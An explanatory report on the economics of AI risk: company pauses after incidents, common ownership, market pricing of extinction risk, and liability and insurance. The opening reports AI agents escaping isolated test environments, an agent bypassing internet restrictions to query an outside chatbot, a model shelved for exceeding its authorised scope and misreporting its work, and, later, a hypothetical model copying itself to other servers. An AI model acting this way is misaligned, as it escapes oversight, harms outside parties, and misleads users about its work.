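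The Hugging Face attack led other companies to examine their own systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic found its agents had also escaped from a testing environment that should have been isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

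In September another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluation and any use of them with outside tools. It permanently stopped training the model involved.

None of these pauses visibly cost the companies much. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, much more slowly than in the previous quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to how its models compared with rivals'. OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and it has been trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout, and a short pause in training costs little while sales continue.

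The companies' managers announced these decisions, and it is unclear whether the trust or the foundation's committee played any part. Even a board that cared only about profit might have paused for two weeks, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers can bring lawsuits and investigations and frighten customers. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to accidents, but poor evidence that they would give up profits to protect outsiders.

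OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it is better evidence. The company had planned to release the model in October, but held it back because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

This decision probably cost OpenAI some sales. By late October thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have added 5% to annualised revenue of $50 billion, each month without it cost OpenAI about $200 million in sales. The 5% is only a guess. But a model that ignores its instructions would have annoyed paying customers, so the delay may have offset part of its own cost.

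OpenAI's written rules also had some effect. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the critical level on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later, with the full cyber capabilities limited to a small group. The rules restricted what OpenAI sold and to whom, but they delayed the launch by a few weeks at most.

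Anthropic also kept releasing models, and Sonnet 5.5 came out six days after Opus 5.5. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier.

Day-to-day use of computing power may be better evidence of a company's priorities than a pause. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety. If research and other internal work took about two thirds of its total computing power, as Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year, safety received about 4% of the total. Gan assumed 5% for a developer in a race.

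### Would investors who own several rivals prefer less racing?

An investor who owns shares in two competitors loses on one when the other takes its customers, so in theory the investor should want both to race less. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an investor with equal stakes in both developers would want both to go slowly, because their combined payoff is then 6, compared with 5 if one races and 4 if both race.

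A stake in a rival deters a developer from racing only if the stake is large enough. In that example, a developer that races always gains 1 point and its rival loses 2. Suppose the developer is Google and the rival is Anthropic, in which Google holds 13.7%. Google would lose about 0.27 points through its stake, less than the 1 point it gained, so it would still race. Racing would hurt Google overall only if it owned more than half of Anthropic.

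Many investors own shares in several rival AI developers. Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both bought more Anthropic shares alongside the listing. Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google was an early investor in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Owning shares in several rivals gives these companies a reason to want less racing, but they also sell chips or computing capacity to developers and would sell less if development slowed.

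Index funds' interests are closer to those of the whole industry, because they hold shares in nearly every large listed company. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of the year such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. That would be only a little over 2% of the company, and the founders could outvote the funds. The funds have larger stakes in Alphabet and Meta, but founders control those companies as well.

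Delaware law does not require directors to protect their shareholders' investments in other companies. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in court that Meta's directors should consider the harm it did to the other companies in its shareholders' portfolios. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company.

Studies of other industries disagree about whether common ownership reduces competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared ownership of American airlines had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, found no such effect. Even if the first estimate is right, raising fares slightly is a much smaller step for a company than delaying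 its main product.

Funds that tried to slow an industry could also face lawsuits. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index-fund managers, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it. Whatever the outcome, the case gives fund managers a reason not to ask several AI developers to delay their models.

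There is no public evidence that a large investor with stakes in several competing AI developers has asked them to slow down. Developers have sometimes tried to prevent this kind of common ownership. In 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI.

The stock market's reaction in September 2026 to Amodei's call for slower development also counts against the theory. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion of market value in two days because traders feared that developers would buy fewer chips. An investor who owned the whole index therefore lost money when a slowdown seemed likely. Prices recovered partly because Amodei and Altman said their companies would not invest less.

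Such an investor could still rationally support a slowdown if the danger is large enough. Suppose a third of a fund is in AI-related shares and a slowdown would lower their value by 10%, so that the fund would lose about 3.3%. If a catastrophe would wipe out the whole fund, the slowdown is worth that loss only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 3.3 percentage points. An investor who accepted even the lower-risk version of Gan's model, where joint action cuts the probability from 25% to 3.8%, should strongly favour a slowdown. An investor who put the total risk at 1% should not support one, because even eliminating that risk would not make up for the loss.

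## Do market prices reflect the danger?

Market prices reflect some of the dangers of AI, but they provide little information about the risk of extinction. Even if investors judged that risk correctly, it would give them no reason to charge a reckless AI developer more for funding than they charge a company that doesn't add to the risk.

The question matters because developers depend on investors' money. If investors ignored the chance of a catastrophe, they would accept too low a return on dangerous projects and fund too many of them. Regulators would also lose a possible warning, since a sudden change in prices can show that investors have learned something.

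### How growth and extinction affect interest rates

Economists who look for signs of transformative AI in prices mostly study the long-term real interest rate, the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation. Suppose someone can either spend $100 now or lend it for a year. They may prefer to spend it now because they are impatient. They may also expect to be richer next year, when an extra $100 will matter less to them, or fear that they will not be alive. They will lend only if the interest makes up for all of this, which gives

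*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *m*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. Aversion to uneven consumption, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. When *γ* is 1, someone who becomes 2% richer values an extra dollar about 2% less.

With 1% impatience, an aversion of 1 and 2% growth, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people who fear becoming poorer save more and accept less interest.

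A risk spread over decades has a much smaller effect on yields. This table shows how many percentage points a steady risk of extinction would add to the yearly yield of a bond that makes one payment at the end:

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 7 | 2.3 |

Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, but poor evidence about whether they expect a 10% chance over 30 years. That smaller risk would raise yields by about 0.35 percentage points, and ordinary news about government borrowing can move them by more than that.

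### Are interest rates too low for transformative AI?

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because real interest rates were low. The American 30-year real yield had ended 2022 at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real yield of −2.4% in 2021. They calculated that if people were certain growth would rise from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data had never passed 5%.

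They supported the link to growth with data on inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, the economy usually grew faster over the next 10 to 20 years. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the graph has far fewer independent observations than points. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, added professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries and found a similar relationship.

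The evidence on how people would respond to a risk of extinction is more indirect. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But these people learned of a personal risk, usually from a doctor, and savers may respond less to a disputed forecast about AI.

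The equation also predicts the level of interest rates poorly even without AI. It predicts a rate of 3% for an economy with ordinary growth, nearly twice the actual yield at the end of 2022. Other forces, such as ageing populations that save more, must have kept the yield down, and they could hide a moderate expectation of faster growth.

By 2025, the 30-year real yield had risen 0.9 points to about 2.5%. Under the equation, that increase could reflect 0.9 points of extra expected growth or a 0.9% yearly chance of extinction. Large government deficits and tighter monetary policy could also explain all of it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

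Companies' spending suggests more optimism than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 and the forecast that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In its model, such spending makes sense only if the firms expect rapid economic growth, though with great uncertainty. The managers who approve data centres may simply be more hopeful than the people who buy government bonds.

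### What happened to bonds when companies released new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies changes in bond yields instead of their level. If investors think AI could transform the economy, news about AI should affect even government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

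US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For ten-year bonds, fewer than 1% of these sets produced such an extreme change within 15 trading days of their dates, and about 4% did within 30 trading days. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, these probabilities rise to 3.9% and 13.2%, so only the shorter window passes the usual 5% standard. A second test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gives weaker results of 8% and 15%.

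The researchers then divided the releases into two groups using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group, where the corrected probabilities were 0.7% and 4.0%. Dropping any one release made little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 index of large American companies showed a clear response.

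Yields fell on news of faster progress, although the equation predicts that they should rise. Taken literally, the equation implies that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, if *γ* is 2, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Unless investors became more worried again between releases, they must have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more at the start, which is hard to reconcile with a total real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

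Economists have proposed other explanations. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca of New York University models an economy of unequal households in which AI automates most labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains may go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. But Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that richer households will control more AI labour when the technology arrives. In that model, interest rates rise substantially before it arrives. Whether the prospect of AI raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who gains from it.

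Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, explain the fall in yields through the government's finances. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days, which by that estimate would take only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth. However, the price of insurance against an American government default barely changed around the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's data, though it probably should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

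The results also depend on which AI models are studied. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open-weight ones. The total effect of AI news on interest rates may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests. Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that bond investors react to AI, but they do not show whether investors are thinking about extinction.

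### Could investors be missing a real danger?

Chow and colleagues gave two possible explanations for low interest rates. Investors might be right that transformative AI is decades away, since anyone with better information could profit by trading on it. If investors were wrong, people who bet on higher rates could together make at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market.

A bet that AI will raise inflation-adjusted interest rates can lose money even if the forecast is right. Suppose an investor borrows a 30-year inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment, sells it and plans to buy it back at a lower price. If the bond's yield rose from 1.6% to 3%, its price would fall by about a third. But if the yield first fell to 0.6%, the price would rise by about a third, and the investor's broker might close the trade before the yield recovered. Investors who expect AI to take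 ten years to transform the economy may therefore wait before betting on it, and prices would adjust late.

Extinction is even harder to bet on, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. An investor can profit only if other people become alarmed first. The blog Strange Loop Canon suggests buying long-dated put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, or betting on higher interest rates or larger price swings.

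Extinction risk could still affect interest rates if it led ordinary people to save less. But a reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* objected that no analyst earns money by working out whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. An analyst can profit from finding a mispriced share, but one who correctly predicts extinction can only advise clients to spend their savings. This is a strong reason to trust bond prices less as evidence about extinction than about growth.

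### Paradise, extinction and smaller disasters

Even if investors were perfectly informed, no one could tell from bond prices whether they expected extinction or paradise. Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an early version of their study, showed that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on prices. If AI made everything abundant, an extra dollar would be worth nothing, as it would be after extinction. People who expected either outcome would have no reason to save, so real interest rates would rise.

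Share prices are no easier to interpret, because faster economic growth can leave them unchanged or even lower them. In a simple model, a share is worth its next dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate of dividends. If investors have 1% impatience and an aversion of 1, the interest rate is 3% when the economy grows at 2%, and 11% when it grows at 10%. A share whose next dividend is $3, and whose dividends grow with the economy, is worth $300 in both cases. With an aversion of 2, the faster growth would lower its value from $100 to about $27, because the interest rate rises more than dividend growth does. A boom in AI shares may therefore reflect profits that investors expect AI companies to take from other businesses, rather than faster economic growth.

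Comparing the prices of two assets does not help either. Suppose two bonds from different companies each promise $100 in ten years and are certain to pay if humanity survives. At 3% interest, each costs about $74. If investors then decide there is a 20% chance of extinction within those ten years, both prices fall to about $60. Andrews and Farboodi show that the price ratio of any two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if money still has value. They used this to test their own results. The prices of long-maturity ordinary and inflation-protected bonds changed relative to each other, so a change in the chance of extinction or paradise cannot fully explain the lower yields.

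The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's listing. The shares rose on the first day despite the company's warning about existential risk. Buyers may have dismissed the warning, or believed it and seen that no other investment would protect them.

Markets can price smaller disasters, because some people survive to collect and some investments do better than others. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies based in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit did worse than other shares, according to research that Chow and colleagues cite. Fear of an AI-assisted cyberattack could similarly lower the share prices of exposed banks relative to the rest of the market.

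Smaller disasters also tend to push safe interest rates down. If consumption fell by 40%, an extra dollar would be worth about 67% more to people with an aversion of 1. A 1% yearly chance of that disaster would lower the safe rate by about 0.67 points, as long as the government still repaid its bonds. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by one point. If investors feared both, the rate could stay almost unchanged. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) uses a similar argument about rare disasters to explain why AI progress could raise share prices, and Andrews and Farboodi note that bond prices might rise too.

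### What a lender or a regulator can learn

A lender to Anthropic has good reason to consider how likely the company is to default if the world survives. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, or a government could ban its best model. The interest rate should cover those risks, and if it rose relative to other companies' rates, that would be a useful sign that lenders had become worried about them.

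A lender has no reason to charge Anthropic more than a bakery for the risk of extinction, because extinction would make both loans worthless. Suppose one developer's work added one percentage point to the yearly chance of extinction, and every investor knew it. The equation implies that real interest rates would rise by one point for every borrower in the world. The developer would pay the same increase as everyone else, even though it had created the risk, so accurate prices alone would not give it a reason to be careful.

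Low real yields are some evidence against a very high chance of transformative AI within ten years, but they do not show that AI is safe. If yields rose sharply, a regulator would still need other evidence to tell whether investors expected fast growth, feared extinction or had become worried about government debt. Prices tied to a particular kind of harm, such as insurance premiums and catastrophe bond prices, could be more informative about accidents that insurers and claimants would survive.

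## Can liability and insurance make companies pay for the risks they create?

Liability and insurance can make a rich AI developer pay for accidents that cost up to perhaps a few hundred billion dollars. But no company could pay for the catastrophes that worry people most, insurers avoid covering them, and the worst would leave no courts to enforce liability. Some scholars therefore propose making developers pay earlier, either in advance or after smaller accidents. These proposals require estimating a risk that experts disagree about.

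### Why a company can ignore harm it could never pay for

If smoke from a factory ruins a neighbour's crops, the neighbour can sue. Liability makes the damage a cost to the company, so an owner who expects to pay will install a filter whenever it costs less than the damage it prevents.

How well liability works depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its activity causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it was less careful than it should have been, which courts usually judge by what the rest of the industry does. If every AI developer rushed its safety tests, a court might find none of them negligent.

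Even strict liability fails when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that the harm it causes exceeds its assets and insurance. Suppose a developer would earn $20 billion by releasing a model that adds a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the release would leave society worse off. But if the developer has $1 trillion in assets, it can lose no more than that. It therefore expects to pay only $10 billion in damages, which is less than it would earn, so it releases the model.

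Now suppose the law required the company to carry $3 trillion of insurance. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least 1% of that, or $30 billion, and the company would not release the model. Any required cover above $2 trillion would be enough to stop the release, even if it were less than the full harm. The company would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because without it, the company could escape the debts through bankruptcy.

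The $1 trillion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, including the money from its listing, came to less than a quarter of that. Its shares were worth about $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, but they would be worth very little after a catastrophe. Shareholders would bear that loss, which gives the company a reason to be careful even if nobody sues. In the example, though, 1% of $1.3 trillion is $13 billion, which is less than the $20 billion gain.

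Fully effective liability would also slow the race between developers, because each would have to take into account the hazard it mostly ignores in Gan's model.

### When do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover the riskiest. They also sometimes pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests.

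In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout has a commercial interest in the answer from working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. The company did not fund the research.

According to Trout, insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise be far too careless. Companies are rarely that careless about accidents that hurt their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. They are more likely to be that careless about rare disasters that hurt strangers. One of the article's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

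Evidence from pollution fits this pattern. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that about 6% of oil and gas producers in Texas left the business immediately after the state began requiring them to hold a bond or insurance. The firms that left tended to be small and to have poor environmental records. Other studies in Trout's survey found that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, insurance did little good and sometimes made companies more careless.

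Trout thinks frontier developers are too careless about catastrophes, and not only because they are racing and their rivals benefit from their safety research. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution. Founders of start-ups also tend to be optimists. There is therefore a lot for insurers to improve, but frontier AI meets only some of the conditions under which they usually succeed:

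| Insurers reduce harm more when | Does frontier AI fit? |
|---|---|
| A few large companies hold large policies | Yes, if only the leading developers had to buy cover |
| The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without proof of negligence | No, there is almost no case law |
| Claims follow soon after the mistake | Probably for a cyberattack, but not for slow social harms |
| The technology changes slowly | No |
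| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it | Not yet for catastrophes |
| One insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work | Only if the law brings such an insurer about |

The liability rule matters because an insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its customers avoid blame for them. The law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about a breach from coming out. Strict liability makes hiding such information less worthwhile, since a victim no longer has to prove that the company was careless.

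Trout concluded that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the damages one owes) was not the industry's main problem, despite having expected it to be. A company can apparently buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that themselves. In 2025 Trout thought a bill of that size might bankrupt Anthropic, but by June 2026 Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments.

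This conclusion depends on considering only harms of about $20 billion. In the worked example, the whole problem is that the company can't pay for harms larger than its assets. Insurance covering the first $20 billion barely helps, because a company with $1 trillion would have paid that amount anyway. The law professor Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance that starts only after the company's own assets run out. That would raise the total available for compensation to $1.02 trillion, but add only $200 million to the company's expected cost. Premiums on this scale would rarely change a decision to release a model, so commercial insurance could make developers safer mainly through inspections and research.

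Trout would use a legal mandate to create an insurer that does such work. Only the leading developers would have to buy cover, for named catastrophes and for at least about $2 billion each. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout hopes developers would respond by setting up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government would force insurers to form a joint pool.

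Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5%. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but would therefore hardly notice the price.

A mutual insurer would have access to its members' engineers, and its members would share the benefits of its research. But the members might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout would therefore accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, which an insurer would struggle to keep if it charged too little for dangerous work.

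A broader mandate would probably achieve much less. If thousands of businesses each had to buy up to $100 million of general AI insurance, insurers would spend little time on each one and would exclude catastrophes from coverage if the law allowed it.

### What insurers sell today

Most of the AI risk that insurers bear is in ordinary policies that never mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage". If a company's AI agent gives a client bad advice, the insurer may have to pay under the company's professional-liability policy, though it charged nothing extra for the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

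Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. In late 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared clauses that exclude losses from generative AI from general-liability policies. Catastrophes were already mostly uninsured. As Trout notes, insurers almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and many AI disasters might take these forms.

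A business can also buy a policy written for AI. The sellers include the start-ups Armilla, Testudo, AiShelter and Trout's employer, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. In an article that counts losses above $100 million as large, Trout found that their products covered only small and medium accidents involving customers. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards. Many of the contributors to their report work for insurers or brokers that would sell this cover.

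Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could be uninsurable, and also wrote that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible danger before they sell shares, so these warnings alone are weak evidence. But they are consistent with what insurers told Trout, who expected insurers to offer not much more than $500 million in catastrophe cover.

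Insurers are cautious partly because many claims could arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, fewer than one year in 500 will bring more than 20 claims, so $200 million is nearly always enough to pay them. If all the businesses depend on one AI model and fail together, the average is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one, so it needs 50 times as much in reserve.

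Real customers are closer to the second case than insurers would like. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure at one of these suppliers. That would protect insurers from ruin, but a frontier developer's customers could not insure against its mistakes.

Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage afterward. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way and growth slowed.

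### Could catastrophe bonds provide the missing money?

A catastrophe bond transfers an insurer's risk to investors. The insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bond and puts the investors' money, called the collateral, in safe assets held by a trustee. If a defined event, called the trigger, occurs before the bond matures, the insurer receives the collateral. Otherwise, investors get it back.

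For example, investors might put $500 million into a three-year bond. They earn the interest on the safe assets plus a premium of 8% a year, or $40 million, which the insurer pays. If the trigger has a 2% chance of occurring each year, investors expect to lose about $10 million a year and keep the other $30 million for taking the risk. The insurer knows it will be paid if the trigger occurs, because the trustee already holds the money. Other investors can also see the premium, which gives the public an estimate of the danger.

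Insurers first used catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and have recently extended them to cyber risks. Long Walk Re, a Bermuda company sponsored by the insurer AXIS Capital, has issued bonds for cyber and property catastrophes since 2023. *Multi-Trigger Crypto CAT Bonds with On-Chain Settlement* (2026) describes a bond for losses on a cryptocurrency network. The design keeps the separate company and the trustee because investors and regulators already trust them.

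*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents catastrophe bonds as a way to move insurers' extreme losses to investors around the world, and Trout and colleagues list them among possible ways to cover the largest AI risks. But nobody has issued one for AI. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), the main obstacle is the lack of an accepted trigger for payouts.

A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind at a weather station passes a certain speed. Anyone can check the speed, and winds that strong usually cause damage. An AI bond could pay out when a major model goes offline for 24 hours, but investors might then lose their money over an outage that did little harm. And if a model put faulty code into its customers' software unnoticed for months, the harm could be enormous, but the bond would pay nothing because the model never went offline. This mismatch between payout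 and loss is called basis risk. A trigger based on insurers' total claims would follow the losses more closely, but the claims could take years to settle, and the total would leave out many losses because of exclusions in the policies.

Even a good trigger might not make any particular developer careful, because if the bond covered accidents across the industry, one developer's recklessness would raise the premium for everyone. The catastrophe bond market is also too small. Investors held roughly $60 billion of these bonds of all kinds in 2025, one-fiftieth of the $3 trillion of cover in the worked example. The premium would also be no better a guide to the risk of extinction than other market prices are.

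### What nuclear power did

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which directed claims to the reactor's operator, required the operator to carry insurance, and promised government money for damages beyond that coverage, up to a limit on total liability. Insurers then formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

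In 1975 Congress added a second layer, which requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the first layer of insurance. The two layers now provide about $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 has cost well over $100 billion, so a similar accident in the United States would leave most victims depending on Congress for compensation.

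Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, and nobody else would be liable for them, so insurers would not have to cover the same accident for several companies. The developers' liability would be capped. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets would increase its expected payment if it had to carry insurance up to the cap. In the worked example, a cap of $3 trillion would stop the release, but a cap of $500 billion would lower the company's expected payment from $10 billion to $5 billion, giving it less reason to hold back.

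The nuclear insurers also inspect reactors. Their pool employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly. These surcharges match the government regulator's findings reasonably well, so they probably reflect real differences in safety. But inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

After that accident, operators realised that one careless company could ruin all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and privately grades them, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the grades affect its premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation. Operators had been required to share the cost of each other's accidents since 1975, but that had not been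 enough to make them regulate themselves.

The nuclear system worked partly because operators also feared the government. In one case the institute helped force out the head of a company by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which could take away the company's licence. The mutual also insures mainly its members' own plants and lost income, which they would want to protect in any case. An AI mutual would have the harder task of making its members care about harm to strangers.

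Nuclear insurance is also the best evidence that insurers might be able to price AI catastrophes without data on past losses. Insurers had very few reactor accidents to study, yet a 1981 analysis found that their premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of operating a reactor. A major government-commissioned study had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual events and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

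Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of. Before the September 11 attacks, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Many did not expect the long closures of the COVID-19 pandemic and had to pay businesses that could not open. Insurers already know about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they might price them fairly well, but an unfamiliar kind of AI failure could surprise them as badly as the pandemic did.

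Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers make up for missing loss data by basing premiums on safety tests of an AI system, much as some cyber insurers pay experts to try to break into a customer's network. But the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so test results go out of date much faster than reactor inspections do. Insurers that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones can still charge by the size of the business. Trout argues that this would at least discourage developers from deploying AI too widely, though it would give them no reason to make each model safer.

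### Paying before the catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed a way to charge developers for risking harm that nobody could pay for. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to a victim's compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil argued that courts should also award them when an AI accident does limited harm but shows that the developer took an uninsurable risk.

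Suppose the release in the worked example also has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion warning accident, through the same fault that could cause the catastrophe. To make the company count the full $100 billion of expected harm, a court would add $500 billion in punitive damages to the award for the accident, because 20% of $500 billion is $100 billion. About $50 billion would be enough to stop this release. The company already expects to pay $10 billion for the catastrophe, and a 20% chance of paying the punitive damages would add about $10 billion more, bringing its expected cost above the $20 billion gain. A company with $1 trillion could pay either award.

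This proposal makes judgment-proofness much less of a problem, but it works only if warning accidents are likely. If a dangerous system seemed safe until it caused a catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which a court could award punitive damages. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation, and in this example they would be 50 or 500 times as large.

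Some catastrophes would leave no courts to hear a liability claim. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to cover the damage from a catastrophe and charge each developer a fee in advance, based on the risk it creates. The promise would be worthless if humanity went extinct, but the fee would still work as a tax. In the example, a fee of $100 billion would stop the release.

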